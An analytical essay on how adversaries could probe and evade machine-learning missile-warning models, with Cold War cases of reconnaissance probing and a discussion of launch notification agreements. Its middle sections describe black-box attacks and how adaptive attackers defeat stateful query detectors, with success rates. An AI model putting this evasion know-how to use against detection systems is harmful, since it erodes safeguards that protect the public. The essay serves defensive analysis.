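Simple voting can fail even without an attack. In the 2018 Uber crash, two of the car's three sensor systems failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have failed. Zhang and colleagues recommend that software keep a running record of each object and add new detections to it, even when the object's label changes. Uber later changed its software to retain an object's earlier positions, and American accident investigators reported that this version would have avoided the collision. In a warning system, the same approach would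 make it harder for an attacker to delay a report by making an object's label keep changing.

### Spare models and voting models

A defender could keep spare models in case an adversary steals the one in use. Zhang and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 images. They divided the training data into three parts, trained a separate model on each, and planned to deploy only one at a time. Under the same black-box attack, a model trained on all the data kept 18 percent accuracy, while the three models kept only 10 to 12 percent because each had learned from a third of the data.

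After a theft, switching to a spare would gain about 3 points of accuracy, because an attacker with a full copy reduced the undivided model to 8 percent, while a spare kept about 11 percent. If nobody steals anything, dividing the data lowers accuracy by about 7 points. On these figures, the spares are worthwhile only if the chance of theft is above about 70 percent and the defender notices the theft. Training every spare on all the data would avoid the 7-point loss, but RAND's other results suggest that an attack on one would probably work on the others.

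Backup equipment doesn't solve this problem either. The 2011 American instruction describes two fixed ground sites that process satellite data in parallel, with one designated prime. If both ran the same warning model, switching sites would protect against a fire or power failure, but the backup would make the same mistake.

Developers can instead run several models and take a majority vote. If three models each miss 10 percent of missiles independently, the majority vote misses only 2.8 percent. But voting helps little if all three were trained on data with the same gap, because they may all miss the same missile.

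The models should therefore differ as much as possible. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, attacks that rely on a surrogate model become much less effective when the target has a different architecture. An attacker can respond by designing an input against several surrogates. Changing the architecture also doesn't fill gaps in the training data, so different simulators, different sensor measurements or rules that need no training would protect better against blind spots.

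Zhang and colleagues suggest combining neural networks with traditional handwritten methods, but cite evidence that the handwritten methods are vulnerable too. The infrared satellites of 1980 compared new signatures with those of known Soviet missiles, so they could have had the same trouble as a trained model with an unfamiliar missile. A rule based on physics might do better. For example, software could flag any launch that reaches the speed needed to cross an ocean, whatever its plume looks like. Nobody would need an example of the enemy's missile to write that rule, but every space launch would trigger it.

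### Random answers

A decision-based attack compares a model's answers to nearly identical inputs. If the defender adds random noise to each input before classifying it, some of those answers will be wrong. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) mentions this as a typical way to weaken an attack while a model is in use.

An attacker can counter the noise by repeating each query and taking the majority answer. If the noise leaves each answer correct only 60 percent of the time, the attacker would need about 65 repetitions to be 95 percent sure of the right one. That many repetitions would be a nuisance for someone querying an image service but impractical for a state that has to launch a rocket each time. But weather and viewing angle already make repeated launches differ, so artificial noise adds less protection than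 it does in a laboratory. It also does little about a true blind spot, where the input may lie so far on the wrong side of the decision boundary that the model mislabels it with or without the noise.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) propose defenses against attackers who can see a model's scores. Random scaling multiplies the raw scores of all classes by the same positive random number, which changes the model's reported confidence without changing which class ranks highest. It does not protect against an adversary who sees only labels, and operators would lose reliable scores unless the defender kept the original scores for them.

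Defenders can also choose between models at random, with fixed probabilities, so that an adversary can't predict which one they will use. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. Suppose model A always misses a certain missile and model B always recognizes it. If the defender always uses A, the missile always evades detection. If the defender tosses a coin before each attack to choose the model, there is a 50 percent chance that all ten missiles in a salvo will evade detection. With a separate toss for each missile, that chance falls to one in 1,024.

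In this example, though, the defender could run both models and report anything that either one recognizes, which would catch every missile. If each model has a false alarm rate of 1 percent and their errors are independent, running both almost doubles the rate to 1.99 percent, while choosing one at random keeps it at 1 percent. Randomizing therefore makes sense mainly for a defender who can't tolerate the extra false alarms.

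A randomized system would be difficult to certify. According to Hayes, Strategic Command certifies satellite data for use in strategic and theater warning and keeps "strict control" of the system's design and procedures through review boards. A board can run a recorded launch through a fixed model once and learn how the model labels it. With a randomized model, the board would need to run the same recording 299 times and get the correct label every time to be 95 percent confident that the model labels it correctly at least 99 percent of the time.

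Computers could run those tests quickly, so the more serious difficulty would come during an alarm. In June 1980, crews recognized false data partly because different command posts saw different numbers of missiles. If each post's software made its own random choices, such disagreements would become normal and crews could no longer treat them as a sign of false data. The defender could avoid this by making one secret random choice per event, sending it to every post, and recording it so investigators could reproduce the result later.

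In a RAND test, Zhang and colleagues secretly scrambled the pixels of each image in a way that an attacker would find hard to copy. The scrambling made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 20 percent. In missile warning, that loss could do more harm than the attacks.

### Detecting the probes

Attackers who search for a model's boundary usually submit many similar inputs, which a defender can look for. The stateful defense in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) records queries and compares each new one with earlier ones. If two are too similar, it refuses to answer or bans the user.

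Chen's version kept a separate record for each account. *Blacklight* (2020) found that this version detected only a small share of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue the attack. The Blacklight defense puts everyone's queries in one record. It rounds the pixel values, converts short stretches of the image into codes called hashes, and keeps 50 of them as a fingerprint. If a new image shares too many hashes with an old one, Blacklight rejects it. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) notes that such defenses had cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as zero.

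Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) later showed, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, that attackers can use the refusals to get past this kind of defense. Their attacker tries inputs that differ by various amounts and sees which ones the service rejects. This tells it how different two queries must be to avoid rejection, and it spaces out the rest of its queries accordingly. The table shows the results against Blacklight. The averages count only successful attacks.

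| Attack | Images | Success without adapting | Success after adapting | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 82% | 1,615 |
| HopSkipJump | ImageNet | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| SurFree | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 81% | 145 |
| SurFree | ImageNet | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary Attack | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 98% | 3,302 |
| Boundary Attack | ImageNet | 0% | 38% | 4,262 |

Feng and colleagues also made Blacklight stricter, which raised its rate of wrongly rejecting harmless images from 0.2 to 0.9 percent, but every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63 percent of the time. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) likewise finds that comparing individual queries for similarity produces false positives and can't reliably stop an attacker who adapts.

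The 2026 evaluations are mixed. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack* reports an attack that Blacklight never detected. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight by altering one pixel in each stretch of the image, which changes the hashes but hardly affects the picture. They also found that Blacklight flagged 96 of 100 harmless sequences of still frames from fixed cameras because the frames looked similar.

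Lee and colleagues then built their own detector. It makes the similarity check partly random and hides the random values from the attacker. When it finds a series of similar queries, it tests whether the model's scores depend on earlier scores in the series, as they should if someone is using each answer to choose the next query. In one test with ImageNet, it caught all 100 attack sequences and flagged none of 300 harmless ones. Feng's adaptive method also failed to beat it within 50,000 queries.

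That last result is less impressive than it sounds. Lee and colleagues used only 20 images from each collection. Their version of the adaptive method also never beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10, although Feng's team had succeeded up to 98 percent of the time. The two teams attacked different classifiers, which could explain the gap, but Lee's version may also have been weaker.

Missile warning gives the defender some advantages over an image service. A state can't hide behind extra accounts, because satellites show where each rocket took off. The defender can keep records for decades, whereas Blacklight clears its record about once a day. Most importantly, the defender doesn't have to refuse anything, so analysts can look for probing without giving the adversary the kind of signal that Feng's attacker relied on.

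The analysts could look for launches with scores unusually close to the reporting threshold. If 5 percent of ordinary launches fall in that zone, the chance that at least four of a state's ten launches would fall there by chance is about one in 1,000. Such a cluster would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't prove intent, because engineers developing a new missile also change it step by step, and ordinary tests from one site can look very similar.

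If an adversary finds a blind spot, the model could give the adversary's rocket a score that is wrong but far from the threshold. To find such cases, analysts would have to compare the model's record with launches known from radar, allies and public announcements. This takes little besides their time, and developers can use each miss they find as an example for retraining.

### Hiding or delaying reactions

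The defender can also make its reactions harder to see. In the earlier example, five launches without a visible reaction raised an adversary's suspicion of a blind spot from 10 to 78 percent. If the defender visibly reacted to one detection in ten instead of one in two, the same five launches would raise it to 16 percent.

Delaying statements about launches helps too. If officials waited six months to discuss a launch, a state that tests four missiles a year would have to plan about two more tests before learning whether the model had detected the first. Officials could also use the same wording for every foreign launch they learn about, including those the model missed but another source revealed. The adversary could then infer less about the model from silence or a change in wording.

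Some reactions are too useful to hide. People need an immediate public alert if a missile may land near them, and commanders may have to protect aircraft by moving them. Secrecy also makes it harder for legislators and the public to learn about failures. The senators' report on the 1980 false alarms revealed useful details about warning procedures, but it also put the faults on public record. Openness can also help calm a crisis.

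A reasonable compromise would be to protect the reasons for a classification more closely than the fact that sensors detected a launch. After a failure, officials could explain its cause and say they had fixed it, but give the exact threshold or missing training cases only to legislators with security clearances. An adversary could still learn these details from a spy or a leak. South Korea or Japan may also announce a launch that Washington keeps quiet about, though the announcement would show only what their own systems detected.

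### Retraining

Retraining can repair a blind spot once the defender knows about it, as RAND's test with radar reflectors showed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks, installing new software takes hours, and training personnel takes weeks. They give no firm estimate for how long it takes to notice the attack, which depends on luck and on how often people check. They also point out that a defender who discovers an attack can keep it from working again, but a surprise nuclear attack would need it to work only once.

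Defenders have to find blind spots in peacetime. They can train a model without recordings of one type of missile, then test whether it detects that type. A failure shows which other unfamiliar types need better simulations. The developers should restore the omitted recordings before they train the operational model.

Adversarial training is still one of the best defenses against small, calculated changes to the input. *RobustBlack* (2024) finds that a simple version is enough to stop most leading black-box attacks, and that newer defenses bring diminishing returns. But in the ResNet-18 test by Park and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 26 points. A warning model with a similar loss would miss more missiles or raise more false alarms every day, in exchange for protection against an attack that may never come. Adversarial training also wouldn't fill a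 gap in the training data, because it uses altered copies of familiar launches.

Frequent retraining makes an adversary's old probes less useful, but each new version can lose an ability the previous one had. To guard against this, the defender could run the old and new models together for several months and have analysts examine every event that the two models label differently. Retraining and checking the models this way would mainly require analysts' time and the work of certifying each version.

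### What human reviewers can catch

In RAND's scenario, people review only the events the software reports as detections. This protects against false alarms, but if the software labels a missile harmless, the reviewers never see it. Defenders worried about evasion also need people to review events the software labels harmless.

Having analysts review every event may be affordable. Space Systems Command's figure is 6,500 potential missile events a month, or about nine an hour. At five minutes each, the review would take about 540 hours a month, roughly the work of three or four full-time staff. The figure may leave out signals that software discards earlier, and more sensitive satellites will produce more events. If there are too many to review, the defender could concentrate on cases where two models or two sensors disagree and add a random sample of the rest. A review that takes hours would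 come too late during an attack, but it could expose a blind spot while an adversary was still testing it.

During an attack, reviewers have only minutes and depend on what the system shows them. A reviewer who sees only the label "space launch" can do little except accept it, but one who also sees the sensor data, the predicted path and the other sensor's report has a real chance of noticing a mistake. The 2011 instruction refers to "walkers" at warning centers. Hayes thinks these are probably officers who move between consoles, compare information and look for discrepancies that specialists at single screens might miss.

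An adversary can respond by overloading the reviewers with false alarms or by striking when procedures are looser. Under the instruction, theater units must switch off their reporting systems, if necessary, when a fault keeps producing false reports. This is sensible when equipment is faulty, but if an adversary had provoked the false reports, switching off would also stop the unit from sending real ones. Before a unit stops reporting, another should be ready to take over, preferably with a different warning model.

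## Weighing the crisis risk of peacetime probing

A state may probe a warning system to prepare for a possible war, but the probe could start one. The most informative probes look most like an attack, and the defender may have only minutes to tell the difference.

Some American planners accepted this trade-off. In July 1964 a CIA official proposed flying OXCART, the U-2's successor, diagonally across the Soviet Union at three times the speed of sound, though the CIA never flew the mission. Soviet radars would have switched on to follow the aircraft, and three satellites overhead would have recorded their signals. The Space Review's *The wizard war in orbit (part 4)* points out that the Soviets might have taken the aircraft for a bomber on a sneak attack.

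### Three routes from a probe to a crisis

The defender might mistake the probe for an attack. How likely this is depends on what the defender believed beforehand:

odds of an attack after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a signal is during an attack than in peacetime. Suppose an unusual launch has a ratio of 1,000. If the defender puts the odds of an attack that day at 1 to 10 million, the launch raises them to 1 to 10,000, and officers will look for another explanation. If the defender starts a tense day with odds of 1 to 1,000, the same launch makes an attack as likely as not. A state that repeats a previously safe probe when tensions are high may therefore be taking a much larger risk than before.

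Even if the defender recognizes the probe as a test of its warning system, it may reasonably suspect that an attack is coming, because a state planning a surprise attack would want to know what the system misses. The defender may then put its forces on alert, which the prober may take as preparation for war.

Spying on the warning network could have the same effect. *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* (Johnson and Krabill, 2020) explains that the victim of a computer intrusion usually can't tell early on whether the intruder wants information or is preparing an attack. It reports that Chinese analysts regard even pure espionage against China's nuclear command networks as highly escalatory. An adversary would run this risk if it broke into a network to read a warning model's labels because launches revealed too little. The argument is plausible, but the paper supports it with reasoning and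 invented scenarios rather than an actual case.

The last route begins after the probe is over. A defender that learns or suspects it has a blind spot may lower its alarm threshold or plan to launch its own missiles sooner. If a defender handles 6,500 potential missile events a month, and a lower threshold raises the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm from 0.01 to 0.1 percent, it will have about 78 false alarms a year instead of eight. One of those could start a crisis years later, and its connection to the probe might go unnoticed.

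### Thirteen lost aircraft

American reconnaissance flights along the Soviet border provide the longest record of probes that ended in violence. *Maybe You Had to Be There*, a declassified NSA study by Peterson, examines the signals intelligence on 13 American reconnaissance aircraft that the Soviets shot down between 1950 and 1964.

The first was a Navy Privateer with a crew of ten, which Soviet fighters shot down over the Baltic on April 8, 1950, after mistaking it for a B-29 bomber. The mistake is easy to understand, since nine of the 13 aircraft were versions of bombers. But it doesn't prove that the Soviets thought an attack had begun, because the Americans also used B-29s for reconnaissance and a single aircraft doesn't look much like an air raid.

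In two cases from 1954, American listeners intercepted the labels that Soviet radar stations gave the aircraft they tracked. On September 4 a Navy Neptune was more than 20 nautical miles from the Soviet coast but flying straight toward it when the stations changed its label from "suspicious" to "hostile". Fighters attacked two minutes later. On November 7 the stations made the same change six minutes before fighters attacked an RB-29 near Hokkaido. The Neptune's heading may have prompted the first change, but the intercepts don't include a reason for either change.

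Other shootdowns look more like deliberate policy than mistakes. On July 1, 1960, a Soviet fighter shot down an RB-47 over the Barents Sea, killing four of its six crew. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, said the plane was over neutral waters and that Nikita Khrushchev had ordered the attack. By his account, Khrushchev congratulated his forces and told them to "keep them from even flying close". If Penkovsky was right, the Soviets knew what the aircraft was doing and wanted it to stop.

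The Americans could not always tell how a flight had ended, even when they were listening. After an RB-47 disappeared near Kamchatka in April 1955, NSA analysts had extensive intercepts of Soviet tracking. The Soviets had called an aircraft "suspicious" but never "hostile", and they had not put extra fighters on alert afterward, which they usually did after an attack. The analysts told the NSA's director that they could not attribute the loss to Soviet action. Russian officials later confirmed that the Soviets had shot the plane down. A state that judges the danger of its probes by such signs could badly underestimate it.

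The defender can also have trouble telling a probe from an accident. In March 1964 an RB-66 with a faulty compass strayed into East Germany and descended toward an area where senior Soviet officers were about to watch a military demonstration, before Soviet fighters shot it down. The NSA treated the flight as a navigational error, but almost 30 years later Peterson still found the coincidence amazing.

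None of the 13 shootdowns led to a war. They show that probes can provoke lethal force, but they are weak evidence that a probe could start a nuclear exchange. The crews died in isolated incidents, and both governments had days to decide what to do next, whereas a government facing an apparent missile attack would not have that long.

### Flights toward the Soviet border in the early 1980s

In February 1981 the United States began a series of air and naval operations near Soviet territory. Fischer (1997) writes in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a monograph for the CIA's history center, that the operations were mainly meant to keep Soviet leaders guessing but also probed for gaps in Soviet warning. Bombers flew over the North Pole, and squadrons headed straight for Soviet airspace and turned away at the last moment. There might be several flights in a week, then none for a few weeks.

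Eighty-three American and allied ships passed undetected between Greenland, Iceland and Britain in 1981 by using radio silence, jamming and false radar signals. During a Pacific exercise in April 1983, US Navy aircraft practiced a bombing run over a small Soviet-held island in the Kurils. The Soviets complained that the planes had flown 20 miles into their airspace and stayed for up to 20 minutes.

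Documentary evidence for the air operations is limited. Fischer relies largely on a 1994 book by Peter Schweizer, who interviewed former officials. One of them, Fred Iklé, said nobody had written anything down. Another recalled reading classified reports on the flights, so documents may exist.

In May 1981, three months after the operations began, KGB head Yuri Andropov told a closed meeting of officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. He announced that the KGB and military intelligence would watch for signs of one in a joint program called RYAN, after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Fischer thinks RYAN may have been partly a response to the American probes. He thinks the probes had exposed weaknesses in Soviet technical warning, and that the Soviets used human spies to compensate.

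If he is right, RYAN is an example of the third route. The Soviets added a source of warning that was much more prone to false alarms, though they didn't mistake the bombers for an attack. KGB officers abroad had orders to look for signs of war preparations, so they were likely to find some. The Soviets also fed such reports into a computer model. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes it as a database of 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, meant to help predict whether and when the United States would attack. By 1984 it put Soviet power at only 45 percent of American power.

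But the link between the flights and RYAN rests mainly on timing, and Fischer's own evidence suggests other causes. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, recalled that Andropov was already gloomy about nuclear war in February 1980, a year before the flights began. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, attributed RYAN to President Reagan's rhetoric and Soviet paranoia. The flights may have strengthened an existing fear, but there is no good evidence that they created it.

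Pressure for faster decisions also came from the Pershing II missiles soon to arrive in West Germany. In February 1983 the KGB cabled its London station that these could reach targets in the Soviet Union in four to six minutes, while missiles from the United States would leave about 20 minutes to react. Fischer infers from the cable's emphasis on very early warning that the Soviets planned to destroy the Pershings before the Americans could fire them. This shift toward faster decisions was dangerous, but the missiles' short flight time explains it well enough without any probing.

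### How close the 1983 war scare came

The danger seemed greatest during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which commanders practiced releasing nuclear weapons. The exercise shows how a defender might mistake peacetime activity for preparation or cover for an attack, though it wasn't a probe. The Soviets flew more than 36 intelligence missions to watch it. Warsaw Pact forces moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. They also suspended all flights except intelligence missions from November 4 to 10, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

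In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers with access to secret files, reviewed these events. The board found "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, Jones and colleagues report, and concluded that the United States might have put relations with them on a "hair trigger". It credited Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, with limiting the danger. He knew that some Soviet forces had gone on alert but did not recommend a matching alert.

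The board called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told Perroots what the Soviet alert might mean. The Defense Intelligence Agency didn't report the halt in Soviet flights until a week after it began. Better and faster warning might have made NATO's response more dangerous.

Other evidence suggests that the scare was less serious. A 1984 American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders didn't see a genuine danger of imminent war. Fischer adds that a researcher who questioned senior Soviet officials found none who had heard of Able Archer, and that Gordievsky didn't include the KGB's supposed emergency telegram among the cables he published. Fischer concludes that the exercise seems to have made more of an impression on the White House than on the Kremlin. The board had better access to American files than Fischer did, but neither could know for certain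 what Soviet leaders were thinking. The State Department's Office of the Historian notes that American officials' views differed significantly and changed over time.

The board's review also does little to settle whether the American flights contributed to Soviet fears. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* calls the review's limited treatment of American actions its main shortcoming. The 1984 estimate had the same gap. It raised the possibility that Western exercises and reconnaissance had influenced Soviet behavior, but nobody had compared the two sides' actions in detail.

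### Korean Air Lines flight 007

On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people aboard. Soviet air defenses had tracked the Boeing 747 for more than an hour as it crossed Kamchatka, left Soviet airspace and then flew over Sakhalin. The Soviets later claimed they had identified it as an RC-135, an American reconnaissance plane that regularly flew a similar route. American intelligence agencies eventually agreed that the Soviets probably hadn't known it was an airliner.

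The best evidence that earlier probing contributed is the aftermath of the Kuril overflight five months before. According to Fischer, Soviet air defenses in the region went on alert for the rest of the spring and summer, and superiors transferred, reprimanded or dismissed some senior officers. A commander who had seen colleagues punished for letting an intruder escape had a strong reason not to let another escape. Lowering a warning model's threshold after a miss would have a similar effect.

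There are several competing explanations. Gordievsky heard that eight of the 11 radars on Kamchatka and Sakhalin were out of service, which would have left little time to identify the aircraft. James Oberg, an American writer who studied the incident closely, rejected the radar explanation and blamed a local commander who was eager to catch the next intruder. A Soviet journalist reported that, after the April overflight, a new law had authorized commanders to destroy any intruding aircraft. If so, the shootdown resulted more from policy than from nervousness. In both Oberg's explanation and the journalist's, the shootdown stems from the overflight, but the two differ on how far Soviet leaders were responsible.

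In a secret memorandum that December, the Soviet defense ministry and the KGB told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that American intelligence had sent the airliner partly to collect data on Soviet air defenses in the Far East. They had no proof, but years of real probes made the claim easier to believe. If a state probes often, its rival may interpret accidents as probes too.

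### A research rocket in 1995

A harmless rocket can raise a nuclear alarm even when no one is probing. In the best-known case, on January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, off Norway's northern coast, to study the northern lights. Its early flight looked to Russian radar operators like that of a missile launched from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable link to his commanders, for the first time. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen, far from Russia.

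Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. An adversary studying Russia's missile warning system could have learned from Yeltsin's remark that this kind of trajectory drew attention at the highest level, and how easily such a probe could have frightened a nuclear power.

Some analysts consider the incident one of the closest approaches to accidental nuclear war. Others think that Yeltsin exaggerated the episode and that the system worked as intended, since the Russians kept tracking the rocket until they could see it was no threat. Relations with the West were also fairly good, so Russian leaders had little reason to expect an attack. The incident shows that a single rocket can raise an alarm, but not that Russia came close to retaliating.

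### The case that probing is usually safe

Most reconnaissance flights passed without a crisis. Fischer estimates that before satellites took over much of the work, the United States flew at least 10,000 and perhaps 20,000 missions along the Soviet and Chinese borders. It lost at least 30 aircraft, a loss rate of 0.15 to 0.3 percent.

Routine contact may also have taught both sides what to expect. NSA analysts discussing the missing RB-47 in 1955 noted that Soviet fighters had often met American reconnaissance aircraft without attacking. Repeated flights gave Soviet crews practice in telling reconnaissance from a raid. A warning model could likewise learn from harmless launches.

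Peterson goes further and takes seriously the idea that the flights helped prevent a general war. On this view, they worked like a "pressure release valve": the two sides could engage in limited violence, and diplomats usually talked afterward. But this is very hard to test, and flight 007 is evidence against it. Fischer writes that whatever debate remained among Soviet leaders about American intentions ended after the shootdown.

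The flights' safe record also sets only a loose upper limit on their risk. If 10,000 independent missions pass without starting a nuclear war, an assessor can say with 95 percent confidence only that the risk was below about 0.03 percent per mission. A true risk of one in 100,000 per mission would be consistent with that record, yet 10,000 such missions would together have an almost 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war.

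An aircraft flying along a border also looks much less like a nuclear attack than a long-range missile does. Repetition makes routine activity less alarming, but an adversary searching for a blind spot has to launch something the defender hasn't seen before. The American flights of the early 1980s were deliberately irregular, to unsettle the Soviets, so they lost much of this calming effect.

Suppose, for illustration, that each unusual launch carries a one in 1,000 chance of starting a serious crisis. The 29 launches needed to establish a 90 percent miss rate would carry a total risk of about 3 percent, and the 299 needed to establish a 99 percent miss rate about 26 percent. An adversary could reduce the risk by testing only launches that look harmless, but it would learn less.

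### Restraint and launch notices

Countries that probe have sometimes made their own missions safer. After the Soviets shot down a C-130 over Armenia in September 1958, killing all 17 people aboard, the Americans began building a warning system in which stations listening to Soviet radar reports would radio an aircraft when the Soviets seemed about to attack it. A worldwide version, White Wolf, was working by mid-1963. After that, according to Peterson, Soviet weapons killed no American on a reconnaissance mission against the Soviet Union or its European allies. White Wolf was probably part of the reason, but satellites and changes in Soviet policy may also have helped.

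In 1970 the United States also stopped flying into foreign airspace to provoke air defenses. After North Korea shot down a Navy aircraft off its coast, a Defense Department study had concluded that the risks outweighed the gains. This kind of restraint is harder with missiles because they can't turn back when the defender reacts, as an aircraft can, and the launch crew can normally destroy a missile only early in its flight.

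The best-established remedy is to announce launches in advance. A 1971 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other before launching missiles beyond their own territory in the other's direction. The agreement did not cover the Soviet training launches of March 1980, because the missiles landed on Soviet territory. A 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area.

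In 2023, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, but said it would keep sending the notices required by the 1988 agreement. New START expired in February 2026, but the 1988 agreement is separate and has no end date, so it should still apply.

Launch notification is uneven elsewhere. Russia and China have a notification agreement, as do India and Pakistan. Members of the voluntary Hague Code of Conduct are expected to announce ballistic missile and space launches, but China and North Korea haven't joined. China did give the United States some notice before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in September 2024. North Korea has fired many missiles without warning.

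Notices make a mistaken alarm less likely, but only if they reach the crews on duty, as the Norwegian case shows. A state can still use an announced launch to test the defender's reaction, though it would learn less because the crews would be expecting the rocket. It could also use the notice as cover for an attack, so crews should check that a launch matches the announced place, time and path.

### Rules on interference and a new channel

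Several agreements protect sensors from interference. New START prohibited interference with the satellites and other systems each side used to check compliance, but that protection expired with the treaty. The 1971 agreement, which has no end date, requires each side to notify the other immediately when its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, if either could create a risk of nuclear war.

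A rule against interference would cover blinding a satellite with a laser or jamming a radar. It would be much less useful against an adversary searching for a model's blind spots, because launching an ordinary rocket doesn't interfere with any sensor. A ban on launches intended as probes would be impossible to verify, since a state could always say it was testing its own missile. A ban on breaking into warning networks would be clearer, but spies already ignore such rules.

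In *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to further talks on AI after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The American announcement included a channel for AI incidents. The channel could help if a warning model indicated an attack and its operators suspected a software error. But the governments would first have to agree that such a warning counts as an AI incident, and duty officers would have to be able to use the channel within minutes. For a suspicious launch, an ordinary military hotline and a missile notification agreement would probably help more.

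### When reassurance answers the probe

Hayes proposes that nuclear states share their warning procedures with one another. He calls this a "necessary and minimum starting point" for meeting their legal duty to do everything possible to avoid nuclear war. If a rival knew that the United States normally waits for a second type of sensor to confirm a warning, it would have less reason to fear a hasty response to one mistaken report. Officers who knew a rival's procedures might also be less likely to mistake a routine step for preparation for war.

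But the same information helps an attacker, who would know that fooling one type of sensor could delay confirmation. The redacted copy of SI 534-16 suggests a partial answer by disclosing warning roles and reporting steps while withholding many measures of performance.

The conflict is sharper when governments share what their systems have detected. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint center in Moscow where officers would exchange warning-system data on missile launches. The center never opened. It might have cleared up an alarm like the one in 1995 within minutes, but it would also have shown each side which launches the other had detected, which a prober would otherwise have had to infer from aircraft movements and leaks.

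A hotline creates the same problem on a smaller scale. A defender that calls to ask about a launch reveals that its system detected the launch and that someone was worried. The more reliably the defender calls, the more an adversary can learn from a launch that prompts no call, as with the regular public announcements in South Korea and Japan.

Launch notices largely avoid this conflict because the launching state provides the information. The defender learns what to expect without disclosing anything about its sensors or model. Governments that want to reassure each other should therefore start with notices and extend them to space launches and shorter-range missiles.

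The next safest step is to share general procedures, particularly a commitment not to launch nuclear weapons based on software output alone. This would reveal nothing about the model's threshold or blind spots. The defender could also call about some suspicious launches that it learned of only from allies or public reports, so that a call would no longer prove that its own system had detected the launch.

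Staying silent would protect the defender's secrets but would not remove the risk of a misunderstanding. A government facing a possible attack should call the adversary, even if the call reveals what its sensors saw. The adversary might learn the result of one probe, but silence could leave both sides guessing during the few minutes when they could still correct a mistake.
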